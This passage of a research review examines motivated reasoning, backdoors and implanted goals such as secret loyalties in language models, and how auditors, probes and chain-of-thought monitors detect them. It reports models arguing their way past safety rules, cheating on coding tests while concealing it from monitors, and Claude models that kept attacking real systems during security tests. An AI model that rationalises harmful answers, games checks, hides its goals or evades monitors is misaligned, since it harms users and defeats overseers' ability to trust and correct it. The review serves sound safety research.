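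To check the scores, one of the two researchers rated 50 examples by hand on the same scale. The two sets of scores matched exactly in 27 cases and differed by at most one point in 46. In one of the other four, one score was 1 and the other was 5. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.802 with the scale split into 1–2 and 3–5, and 0.864 with it split into 1–3 and 4–5.

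The agreement is good, but all 50 examples came from round eight of a single setting, in which a model trained to prefer immediate rewards had to follow principles favouring later ones. The check doesn't cover the harmful requests. The signs Gemini looked for also appear when a small model is confused and reasons badly. Ten rounds of training on a few hundred questions could make a model less coherent as well as less obedient, and some of the rise in scores may reflect the lost coherence. But confusion doesn't explain why the bad arguments kept favouring the rewarded answer.

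As training went on, the justifications persuaded the original Llama 3 8B, a small reviewing model, on more and more questions, but they fooled Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on at most two of 60.

### Objections to the experiment

In the four choice settings, the system prompt told the model to say which answer it thought was correct and then work through the principles. A model is likely to defend an answer it has already named, so the prompt may have produced the effect. Howe and Carroll reply that the model writes its whole response in one pass and knows from the start that it will have to reconcile its answer with the principles. This reply is weak, since a model can know that and still commit to an answer too early.

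Their experimental check is more convincing. They dropped the request for an initial answer and told the models to follow the principles rigorously. The models obeyed more on average, but in most settings obedience still fell and motivated reasoning still rose over the rounds, though less smoothly than before. The order of the prompt accounts for part of the effect. The effect also appeared in the harmful-request setting, which never asked for an answer first.

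A second objection is that results from an 8-billion-parameter model are weak evidence about the much larger models that companies deploy. Howe and Carroll expected the result to hold for larger models but tested no other model, and they ran each experiment only once.

Some evidence on larger models comes from accidents. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had put them online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems, one of which was motivated reasoning. The technology news site TechSpot reports that a model explained away evidence that its surroundings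 were real. Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising that the system was probably real, while an internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was unrelated to the exercise.

These were capable models, and nobody had trained them to attack outsiders, so the habit isn't confined to small models or contrived rewards. But the company based its diagnosis of "motivated reasoning" on a few cases, with no comparison group. The models also had good reason at first to believe they were in a simulation, because the testers had told them so.

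The third objection matters most for implanted goals. The tendencies that Howe and Carroll trained were not covert. The model openly recommended the gamble or answered the harmful request, so anyone could see the breach by comparing the answer with the principles. A model with a covert loyalty to a supplier would give a recommendation that might be reasonable, so the reader would have only the argument to judge by. The training data was also entirely one-sided. Howe and Carroll leave open whether a dataset with 5% bad examples would have the same effect 5% of the time or none at all.

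### When the opposing rules are trained in too

In the Llama experiment, the tendency came from training and the opposing principles came from the prompt. A real model with an implanted goal would usually have both in its weights, because its developers would also have trained it to hold certain values. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tested this arrangement on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model.

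The researchers first trained the model to follow a constitution of five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favour America. The last two were easy to measure because the original model didn't have those preferences. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering harmful requests reworded as mathematics problems and penalise it for answering plainly worded ones. This created a backdoor, with the rewording as its trigger. For comparison, they gave the same reinforcement learning to the original model, which had never learned the constitution.

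The original model's rate of harmful answers to the reworded requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The rule-trained models had reached 60% by then and caught up by step 120. When the researchers kept rewarding obedience to the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65%.

The reasoning differed much more than the answers did. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the rule-trained models argued that their rules didn't apply. The original model did so before 34% of its harmful answers. In one chain of thought, a model dismissed a makeshift blade as "just a small weapon". In another, a model reasoned that card fraud caused no physical harm and so didn't break the rule. The original model often treated the request as an ordinary problem to solve.

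Teaching the model rules thus gave it material for its arguments, and by the end of training it refused hardly any more often. The 34% figure comes from a model that already had some rules, since OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-20b to refuse harmful requests. The results also come from only one model, and each version of the constitution was used in only one training run.

Khursheed and colleagues wrote three versions of the constitution: one that gave no reasons for the rules, one that said the model must follow them because the constitution assigned them, and one that derived the other rules from the pro-America one. Models trained on each version made excuses about equally often. By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that training on reasons improved behaviour more than training on good behaviour alone, though no later training in their work rewarded the opposite behaviour.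 Reminding Khursheed's models of the constitution, in the prompt or at the start of the reasoning, didn't bring harmful answers back near their original level.

Khursheed and colleagues see one advantage for developers in this, because a monitor could watch for a model that reasons its way out of its rules. But in their second experiment, the later training rewarded cheating on coding tasks, and on one of two coding tests all three monitors caught fewer of the rule-trained models' cheats than of the original model's. The rule-trained models seemed to cheat on tasks where cheating was harder to spot. Khursheed and colleagues also cite earlier work by Colognese and Ward (2026) on models trained to have an anti-cheating character. The models that learned to cheat anyway wrote more motivated reasoning and left more of their cheating unmentioned.

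A model can even use a prohibition on cheating to justify cheating. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four models on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating, with a prompt that forbade it. The prohibition delayed and reduced the cheating but did not prevent it. One model's reasoning correctly identified a trick as cheating, then described using it as a way to prevent cheating. When the models learned about the test set-up from training documents and the prompt did not mention cheating, the two Qwen models concealed their cheating in the reasoning about 30% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B did so nearly always. The models mainly concealed it by leaving it out of their reasoning rather than disguising it.

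### Signs in the model's internal activity

If a model settles on its conclusion before it starts to reason, there may be evidence of this inside the network. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for such evidence in three small open models: Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. They asked each model multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with a hint pointing to one of the options. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly already given, or a tag in the question's formatting.

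They labelled each hinted response by comparing it with the model's response without the hint. They called a response "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option, "aligned" if it would have chosen that option anyway, and "resistant" if it kept its own different answer. They then discarded every chain of thought that mentioned the hint, so their motivated cases are also unfaithful, and the category is narrower than Howe and Carroll's.

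They used this data to train probes, small classifiers that predict the label from a model's internal activity. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random motivated case higher than a random case of the other kind. Random guessing gives 50%.

The first set of probes read the activity just before the model began to reason. They separated motivated from aligned cases about as well as GPT-5 nano did after reading the whole chain of thought. On the harder task of picking out motivated cases from all the others, they scored between 65% and 82%. The second set read the activity at the end of the reasoning and beat GPT-5 nano clearly on Qwen and Gemma and narrowly on Llama.

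Another probe predicted the hinted option at each point in the reasoning. In one example with Qwen, its accuracy was 99% at the start, fell in the middle almost to the 25% expected from guessing, and was back at 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. Someone reading the middle of such a chain would see reasoning that looks independent of the hint, and the probe couldn't have shown otherwise at that point.

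The early probes suggest that a model is already leaning towards the hinted answer before it writes anything, but they don't show that it has decided to rationalise. In aligned cases the hint points to the option the model would have chosen anyway, and in motivated cases it points elsewhere, so a probe could score well by detecting whether the model finds the hinted option plausible. Mirtaheri and Belkin don't know which features their probes rely on, and they note that models may process correct and misleading hints differently. GPT-5 nano is a small model, and a stronger one might have caught more.

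The early signal doesn't seem to be limited to hints. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that before an open reasoning model had written any reasoning, a probe could largely predict whether it would refuse a request.

Such probes would be harder to use on an implanted goal. Mirtaheri and Belkin could label their examples because they could remove the hint and ask again. A developer who doesn't know what goal a model has, or whether it has one, can't remove the goal to see which answers change. A developer with a copy of the model from before the suspected tampering wouldn't have this problem.

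### Excuses that nobody trained

Models also justify breaking their rules when they have not been rewarded for breaking any. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied nine open reasoning models made by training ordinary, safety-trained models on mathematics, science or code. A jailbreak is usually a user's trick for getting past a model's safeguards, but these models came up with their own reasons to bypass them. When asked for a plan to steal customers' card details, one model suggested in its chain of thought that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences, although nothing in the request indicated this. Others concluded that a question was hypothetical or meant for a story.

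The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests, but after the reasoning training they did so for 60% to 95%. GPT-5 checked each chain of thought for such excuses, and its judgments agreed well with the researchers' reading of 250 chains. The excuses appeared with 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, so a large share of the failures had some other cause.

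The models could still identify harmful requests. In more than 85% of the cases with excuses, the chain of thought also identified the request as harmful or illegal. When asked directly whether a request was safe, three of the models correctly called it unsafe 95–99% of the time. The models also didn't copy the excuses from their training data. The data for one family, s1.1, is public and has only 1,000 examples, and the researchers found none of the common phrases in it, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical".

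Yong and Bach then tested whether the excuses had any effect. In the smallest s1.1 model, they found one direction in its internal activity that tracked its willingness to comply and another that tracked how harmful it perceived a request to be. Whenever the model wrote an excuse, they had it rewrite that sentence until it was no longer an excuse, leaving the earlier text unchanged. Across 102 cases, the excuses raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9, while the replacement sentences lowered compliance by 0.2 and raised perceived harmfulness by 0.1. Artificially raising perceived harmfulness after an excuse made the model refuse more often.

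So the excuses helped lead the model to comply, rather than only justifying a decision it had already made. However, the same model's compliance score was already strongly positive after it had read the request and before it wrote anything. A reasonable interpretation is that the mathematics training made the model inclined to help with anything, and the excuse then weakened its remaining resistance. This would also fit the hint experiments, in which the probes found a lean towards the hinted answer before the reasoning began but couldn't predict every outcome from it.

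The researchers fixed the problem by adding just 50 examples of careful safety reasoning to the 1,000 training examples. The retrained model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its ability at mathematics and science. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an excuse that it didn't act on, so a monitor that flagged every excuse would raise many false alarms.

An implanted goal may not be as easy to repair. The excuses in this study were a by-product of training on something else, and nothing in that training rewarded them. Khursheed and colleagues' models had far more instruction in avoiding harm, yet they gave harmful answers once the reward favoured doing so.

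### Shortcuts in the training data

*When Thinking Backfires* traces the excuses models make after training on mathematics to the kind of reasoning in the worked solutions. Yan, Xu and colleagues examined models' chains of thought on mathematics problems and harmful requests and found the same three shortcuts in both. In the first, which is very close to motivated reasoning, models seek confirmation of an initial answer without re-examining it. In the other two, they rely on a familiar option or interpretation, or settle for doing part of what the user asked.

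To rule out that any training on mathematics text would have the same effect, the researchers first trained models on the same kind of questions but with answers that only copied out earlier information. They measured misalignment as the share of 300 harmful requests that a model answered harmfully, as judged by GPT-4.1. Misalignment fell by 0.05 percentage points in these models, compared with a rise of 5.27 points in models trained with real solutions.

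To separate the effect of the kind of reasoning from that of its length, they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite a set of long worked solutions to school mathematics problems in two ways. One version removed the shortcuts and the other introduced them, with both similar in length. They then fine-tuned eight models on each version. The changes in misalignment are in percentage points, and the last column shows the difference between the versions.

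| Model | Shortcuts removed | Shortcuts introduced | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −5.69 | +22.17 | 27.86 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | −6.77 | +21.27 | 28.04 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.30 | +7.66 | 7.36 |
| OLMo2-1B | +1.00 | +0.29 | −0.71 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −2.07 | +21.07 | 23.14 |
| Phi3.5-MoE | −0.65 | +5.73 | 6.38 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +29.20 | +36.00 | 6.80 |
| OLMoE-7x1B | −0.72 | +4.63 | 5.35 |

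All eight models became more misaligned after training on shortcuts, while five improved after training on the controlled reasoning. The average gap between the two versions was 13 points. This is strong evidence that the kind of reasoning matters, because the mathematics and length were about the same in both.

OLMo2-1B's rate of harmful answers rose by 0.29 points with the shortcuts. That is about one extra harmful answer in 300, which is within measurement noise, so seven clear cases is a fairer count than eight. Mixtral-8x7B got much worse even with the shortcuts removed, so something else in the training must have damaged its safeguards. There was also no version with the long solutions left unedited. GPT-4o-mini may have made the controlled solutions more careful than ordinary ones, so it isn't clear whether ordinary long solutions would have been harmless.

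The researchers also inserted the shortcuts directly into the reasoning of models that had received no extra training. They compared each shortcut with a control that steered the model away from it, and misalignment was higher with the shortcut in 19 of 24 comparisons, by about 10 points on average. A model can therefore pick up these habits from its own earlier sentences as well as from its training.

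This suggests that an attacker could easily prepare a model for an implanted goal by training it on correct answers with lazy reasoning, since the data would look harmless to anyone who checked only the answers. None of these researchers tried this with an implanted goal.

### Whether longer reasoning makes it worse

Experiments that directly vary the length of reasoning give contradictory results. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) limited how much three DeepSeek-R1 models could reason before answering harmful requests. On one test, harmful answers became steadily rarer as the limit fell from 1,024 tokens to single digits, and were rarest with no reasoning. On a second test, which used more elaborate attacks, the rate of harmful answers stayed high until the reasoning was extremely short.

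*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found, by contrast, that more reasoning led to more safe responses. In its tests, the model had to infer a harmful purpose from pieces scattered through a long text. Raising the reasoning effort from low to medium increased the share of safe responses from 27.0% to 64.6%, and high effort increased it to 80.4%. Going from medium to high more than doubled the amount of reasoning for a smaller gain.

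The most likely explanation is that the models in these two studies failed for different reasons. A model that has to piece together a harmful purpose from scattered clues can't refuse until it understands the request, and more reasoning helps it do so. The researchers who tested such requests report that their models missed the harm less often at higher reasoning effort, though they caution that this may not be the only reason for the improvement. The models that Yong and Bach studied received openly harmful requests and usually recognised the harm in their first few sentences, so the rest of their reasoning could only confirm that judgment or explain it away.

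On this account, the effect of longer reasoning on an implanted goal should depend on whether the model already sees the goal as violating its values. If a model had never noticed that its supplier recommendations cost users money, more reasoning might lead it to notice. Khursheed and colleagues' models already knew about the conflict, since they cited the rule against harm and then argued that it covered something else.

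## When models state their trigger or goal while reasoning

A model may argue for a trained goal without ever stating that it has one. But in the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, o3-mini sometimes named a "bad boy" persona in its reasoning, and a model with an implanted goal could likewise state its goal.

A model's reasoning can reveal its trigger, its goal, or the goal's influence on its answer. Suppose the model's loyalty to the parts supplier becomes active only when a user's message contains a certain order code. The model might reveal the trigger by mentioning the code, or the goal by writing that it wants this supplier to get the order. It might reveal the goal's influence by writing that it is choosing the supplier for that reason, although the rival is cheaper.

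A developer who knows the trigger can search for it in other inputs and train against it, even without knowing the goal. A developer who knows the goal knows what to test for, but not which past answers it affected. A statement about influence gives the reader reason to distrust one particular answer. Mentions of a trigger are the easiest to misread, because a model may mention an odd code like any other detail of the message, without connecting it to its own behaviour.

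### Describing behaviour learned from examples

Models can sometimes describe an implanted behaviour even though their training examples usually only show it. Betley and colleagues reported this in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of its set-ups on open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). They trained one model to prefer gambles, another to write insecure code, and others to play a game in which the model steers a person into saying a secret word. They then asked each model short questions about itself, such as whether the code it writes is secure.

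After ordinary fine-tuning, the gambling model described its tendency correctly in every answer, and the coding model did so in 82% of answers. The word-game models did so in 72% with one secret word and 68% with another.

A model need not examine itself to do this. Bozoukov and colleagues found that adding one fixed direction to a model's internal activity reproduced nearly all of the effect. A constant push towards risk could make a model both choose gambles and answer "risk" when asked what it prefers.

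The directions for gambling and for insecure code were almost unrelated. When the researchers applied the direction for one behaviour to questions about the other, only 10–22% of answers showed any awareness. So an auditor who implants a harmless habit and finds that the model reports it can't conclude that the model would also report a hidden loyalty.

### Naming a trigger

Triggers are harder for models to report than tendencies. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, note that even advanced models could not name their triggers in experiments by Betley's team. The usual explanation is the reversal curse. The trigger always comes before the bad behaviour in the training data, so the model learns to get from the trigger to the behaviour. Naming the trigger requires getting from the behaviour to the trigger, and models are bad at reversing what they have learned.

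One remedy is to add reversed training examples, which give the model a response and ask what question led to it. Betley's team had some success with this on Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o. Shen and colleagues tried it on two smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and scored each guess from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the true trigger. The models scored 0 without reversed examples, and with them the best of 200 guesses averaged only 0.02 for one model and 0.042 for the other.

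The researchers then added reinforcement learning. They told the model what a backdoor is, asked it to reason about whether it might have one, and had it propose a trigger. They scored each proposed trigger by attaching it to ten prompts and measuring how often the backdoored model misbehaved, with a bonus for short triggers. They did this for five backdoors, and afterwards the scores ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. In four of the five cases, the reward jumped over a short stretch of training.

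This is partly a search, because the model is rewarded for guesses that work, but it probably isn't only a search. Training used roughly 8,000 guesses per backdoor (100 prompts, eight proposals each, ten passes), and one of the triggers was "brutally Scottish", which blind guessing would be unlikely to find. The method also assumes that the defender knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for. That is reasonable for a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests, but someone looking for a secret loyalty might not know what the loyal behaviour looks like.

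The reversal curse matters less when the trigger is in the prompt. A reasoning model that receives the order code only has to mention it, not recall it. Training can make this reliable. The three models that Huang and colleagues trained to name a known trigger did so every time. Without such training, whether a model mentions the trigger depends on whether it tends to write down what influenced it.

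### What models say about hints

Researchers have mostly measured that tendency with hints. They ask each question with and without a hint, as Mirtaheri and Belkin did, but then count how many of the chains of thought that led to the hinted option acknowledge the hint.

The best-known results are from 2025 and concern models that developers have since replaced. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that, in work by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using hints in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When reinforcement learning had taught models to use such hints to earn reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

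Young ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, most of them current at the start of 2026, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. According to a Claude Sonnet 4 judge, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's role in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was almost unrelated to model size. The strongest closed models of late 2026 may behave differently.

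The higher figures don't show that models have become more open since 2025. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in one study and 74.8% in the other. Young's hints were more explicit, his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the provider may have updated the model in between.

Young also scored the same cases with a second method, which searched for key phrases and then passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. The phrase search counts any mention of the hint, whereas the Claude judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it, a difference that is relevant to implanted goals.

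| Hint in the prompt | Reasoning depends on the hint (Claude judge) | Hint mentioned (phrase search, then panel) |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

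The professor row shows the gap most clearly. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but the judge concluded only about half the time that their reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. The equivalent in a backdoored model would be disclosing the trigger but not its influence. The phrase search must have missed some mentions, since it scored lower than the judge on the metadata hints.

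Whether a reader looks at the chain of thought or the final answer matters even more. A rougher keyword count found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young interprets this as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked the model to pick one option, which hardly calls for discussing anything else in the answer. Either way, a user who sees only the answer would miss most disclosures.

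The counting rule can also lower the rate artificially. Young counted every switch to the hinted option, whether or not the model's original answer was right. A model that is unsure between two options can switch to the hinted one by chance, and it then has no influence to acknowledge. *CRoS* (2026), which trains models to reason more faithfully, counts only cases in which the hint turned a correct answer into a wrong one. It also uses open-ended questions, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

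A chain of thought that leaves out a hint may also be incomplete rather than misleading. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sampled many answers to each question. With 16 samples, the rate of acknowledging a professor's opinion given as a hint came close to 0.9 for one small model, gemma-3-4b-it, but stayed below 0.5 for two others. Extra samples made little difference for hints in metadata or in a pattern of black squares.

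Whether a model acknowledges a hint can also depend on whether the hint seems helpful or harmful. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, working on 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An implanted loyalty that leads to reasonable-looking recommendations might resemble a helpful hint more than a harmful one.

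Hints are a fair stand-in for triggers, since both are in the prompt, but a poor one for implanted goals. A model can cite a hint, such as a professor's opinion, as a reason for its answer. An implanted goal is in the weights, and the hint experiments don't test whether a model can describe a goal that doesn't appear in its context.

### Questioning models with a known hidden goal

Auditing experiments come closer, because the researchers know what the model is hiding. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit invented flaws in the system that scored its answers, such as a supposed preference for answers that mention the populations of countries. They then trained it not to admit this. *AuditBench* reports that three of four teams of human auditors discovered the objective, though not by asking the model. Lamerton and Roger report that direct questioning succeeded 0% of the time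 under realistic conditions, whereas tools that inspect the model's internal features could recover the objective.

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) asked an open replication of this model, built on Llama-3.3-70B, to review its own answers for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring system), and it never admitted any.

This silence results from the extra training, and a model without it might confess. *AuditBench* trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have 14 different hidden behaviours, some on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others on documents that described it. Before any training against confessing, all the versions trained on documents frequently confessed when asked, but most of those trained on conversations did not confess reliably.

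This makes sense if repeating a description is easier for models than working one out. An attacker who implants a goal through demonstrations might therefore get a model that doesn't state the goal while reasoning, without training it to hide anything.

Training against confession then made the models confess much less often, especially when it penalised confessions as well as rewarding denials, but the behaviours remained. Some models in this collection may have little to confess, however. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller versions, based on Qwen3-14B, and found that only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out and clearly more often than the untrained model.

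### The secret-loyalty audits

Lamerton and Roger's models acted on their loyalty to one politician in about 70% of the test conversations that met its activation condition. The researchers also tested whether auditors with different amounts of information could get the models to admit the loyalty. Some auditors knew only that models can have hidden objectives, or that they can have secret loyalties. Others also knew either the activation condition or the politician.

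The researchers questioned the models directly and also used a scratchpad. They wrote the opening lines of a supposedly private note, in which the model had to avoid revealing whom it served, and let the model continue. They collected 30 responses for each model, method and level of knowledge.

Auditors who didn't know the politician got no admission from any model with either method, even when they knew the activation condition. Once they knew the politician, direct questioning produced an admission in 10%, 17% and 10% of responses from the 1.5-, 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, while the scratchpad still produced none. With 30 responses per test, a true admission rate of a few percent could easily have produced no admissions.

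These were not reasoning models. Qwen-2.5-Instruct answers directly unless asked to reason, and the auditors wrote the opening words of its scratchpad. The experiment does not show how often a loyalty would come up in a reasoning model's chain of thought. The questions also came from auditors, not from users with the extreme views that activate the loyalty. Reading a reasoning model's chain of thought while the loyalty is active would be a more direct test.

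The training data may explain the models' silence better than concealment does. The models learned the loyalty from example conversations, none of which needed to describe it, and the researchers did not train them against confessing. They resemble the versions in *AuditBench* that learned from conversations and often failed to confess. Bozoukov's gambling model also learned from examples and described itself easily, but its tendency was simple and always active, which is much easier to describe than a loyalty to one politician that applies only to certain users.

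Models sometimes admit to goals they don't have. Lamerton and Roger warned their automatic judge that models under pressure often make up hidden objectives to satisfy a leading question. The judge flagged 106 responses as revealing the loyalty, but a manual check confirmed only 71 of them. When researchers in *AuditBench* pushed models' internal activity towards honesty, the models often confessed to misalignment they didn't have, which sent the auditing agent after false leads.

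### Training models to report their objectives

Developers could instead train models to disclose hidden objectives. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges. In each one, the model answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. None of the exchanges involved a hidden objective.

The researchers tested the model on long tasks in which the system prompt gave it an objective and told it to keep this confidential. In one, the model had to book flights for visitors but use only American Airlines, even though the airline's flights were far more expensive. This resembles the loyal supplier case, except that the goal is in the prompt. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

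The F1 score for the answers combines the share of hidden objectives that questioning detects with the share of detections that are correct. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective and scored 0, while the fine-tuned model scored 0.98. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details from the fine-tuned model, depending on the task, and none from the original.

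Most of the training's effect disappeared when the researchers trained the model only to admit mistakes that someone else had put into the conversation, and not to make the mistakes itself. The effect also mostly disappeared when the admissions matched the facts but contradicted what the model believed. This suggests that the model has to practise reporting its own view and can't learn to admit mistakes from factually correct admissions alone.

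This may not work on an implanted goal, for two reasons. First, the objective was in the prompt, so the model could repeat it, but as Li and colleagues acknowledge, a model might be unable to put a trained-in loyalty into words at all. Second, the fine-tuning reduced how often the model obeyed the system prompt over a conflicting user instruction, from 72% to 61%. The system prompt told the model to keep the secret, so some of the confessions may reflect weaker obedience. Li and colleagues think this contributed but wasn't the main cause.

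Dietz and colleagues did test a goal in the model's weights. They trained an "honest persona" in a set of added weights that are off while the model answers and are turned on afterwards to review the answer. The training examples covered failings such as flattery and invented statistics, but not the flaws that the hidden objective exploited.

The honest persona flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a flaw and cleared 95.3% of those that did not. An untrained Llama reading the same answers caught only 46.1% of the exploits, so the persona was using knowledge that the text alone didn't provide. The persona's reviews sometimes named the invented flaw. Its figures are the best from several versions of the review instruction, and the researchers trained each configuration only once. Versions in which the added weights could act only on text after the answer did worse, at 85–87% overall.

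In both experiments, the disclosure came after the answer, in response to a question. Li and colleagues cite the work closest to disclosure during reasoning, in which Turpin and colleagues (2025) trained models to mention cues in the prompt. The models then also mentioned reward hacking in their chains of thought. A similar approach might work for triggers, since they are also in the prompt.

### Why a disclosed goal remains

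Stating a goal doesn't change a model's weights, and it may not change the answer. After fine-tuning, Li and colleagues' model confessed far more often, but it completed its hidden objectives about as often as before and evaded a monitor equally well. In Dietz's experiment, the statement of the goal and the answer are separate by design, because the honest persona is off while the model answers.

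Disclosure can help a developer remove a backdoor. Shen and colleagues paired the triggers that their trained model proposed with safe responses, then retrained the original backdoored model on these pairs. For a backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, this reduced the trigger's success rate from 79.4% to 4.7%. Using triggers that the model had proposed before it learned to name the right one reduced the rate only to 71.5%. The retraining worked because the disclosure was accurate. Developers still need to check over time that the backdoor has not come back, as backdoors did on Llama.

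A disclosed goal would be harder to train against than a disclosed trigger. A developer can add a trigger phrase to a thousand prompts, but a goal such as a loyalty could affect many kinds of request, and the developer would have to guess which ones.

### Why silence proves little

If a model's chain of thought doesn't disclose an implanted goal, the model may not have one. It may also be unable to describe its goal, have been trained to deny it, or have happened not to mention it in that sample.

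Weckauff and colleagues found that some harmful models identified themselves as the aligned system. They also showed each model one of its own answers next to an alternative and asked which it would be more likely to give. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was very harmful. A preliminary analysis of the models' internal activity suggested that harmful behaviour and self-description lie along almost independent directions, so training could change one without changing the other.

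The more likely a model with a covert goal is to disclose it, the more a reviewer should be reassured when nothing turns up. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a secret loyalty, and that a loyal model would disclose it during the review half of the time. If nothing turns up, the chance falls to about 5%. If a loyal model would disclose it only 2% of the time, the chance barely falls, to 9.8%.

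Nobody knows how often a real model with an unknown goal would state it while reasoning. Researchers could estimate this rate by implanting several kinds of goals in copies of the same model, with and without training against confession, and counting how often each copy discloses its goal in its chain of thought while the goal is active. The estimate would hold only for goals that resemble the implanted ones, since Bozoukov and colleagues found that a model's ability to describe one behaviour didn't carry over to another.

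## When the written reasoning does not affect the behaviour

Reasoning can weaken or protect an implanted goal only if the model's answer depends on the reasoning. If a model would recommend its favoured parts supplier whatever it wrote beforehand, a fair comparison in its chain of thought would not help the user, and a slanted one would do no extra harm unless someone read and believed it. Foerster and colleagues' model had this kind of gap between reasoning and answer, as it usually gave clean answers after corrupted reasoning.

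A model's written reasoning can change its answer even when the model could have answered without it. Similarly, a person who can add two numbers in their head may still write out the sum, make a mistake and give the wrong total.

### Why some goals need written reasoning

A model produces each token in one forward pass, a single trip through the network's layers from first to last. If a late layer computes a result, earlier layers can't use it during that pass. They can use it only if the model writes a token that reflects it and reads that token on the next pass. Korbak and colleagues therefore argue that a long enough series of steps that depend on one another has to go through the text. The limit applies only to dependent steps, since a network can do a vast number of independent calculations in parallel.

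Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure this limit by opaque serial depth, the longest sequence of operations a model can perform between two points that a person can read. They calculate it by breaking the network into simple operations on one or two numbers and finding the longest path. Adding four numbers takes two steps, for example, because the network can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. The depth is at most 4,490 for Google's open Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights and at most 11,662 for the one with 27 billion.

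These figures count elementary arithmetic operations, so they don't translate directly into steps of an argument and are more useful for comparing designs. In the smallest Gemma model, doubling the length of the text adds only 8 operations. In a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from each token to the next, the depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. It grows far more in designs that feed the model's internal state back in place of words, if people can't read that state. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent designs for this reason.

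A fixed backdoor is far below any such limit because the model only has to recognise a phrase and produce a set response. A flexible loyalty can require much more. Suppose a factory asks the loyal model for a maintenance schedule. The model has to notice that the schedule affects which parts the factory will buy, work out which schedule favours its supplier, and judge whether an engineer would object. Each step depends on the one before, so the model may have to work through them in writing.

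However, many loyal acts are simpler than that. For example, naming the favourite from a list of two takes no planning. Lamerton and Roger's models usually acted on a fairly subtle political loyalty without writing any reasoning.

### Needing to reason about the task but not the goal

A model may need written reasoning to do its task but not to pursue its covert goal. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of necessity. The examples below apply them to the loyal model.

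| Level | What the model needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It may need no written reasoning | It chooses between two suppliers and names its favourite |
| 1 | It needs reasoning for the answer, but can apply the goal separately | It works out which parts fit an old machine, then picks its supplier's |
| 2 | The goal acts through the reasoning, with no passage devoted to it | Its estimates of wear, price and delay all come out slightly in the supplier's favour |
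| 3 | It needs a run of consecutive forward passes devoted to the goal | It plans a series of orders that will make the factory dependent on the supplier |

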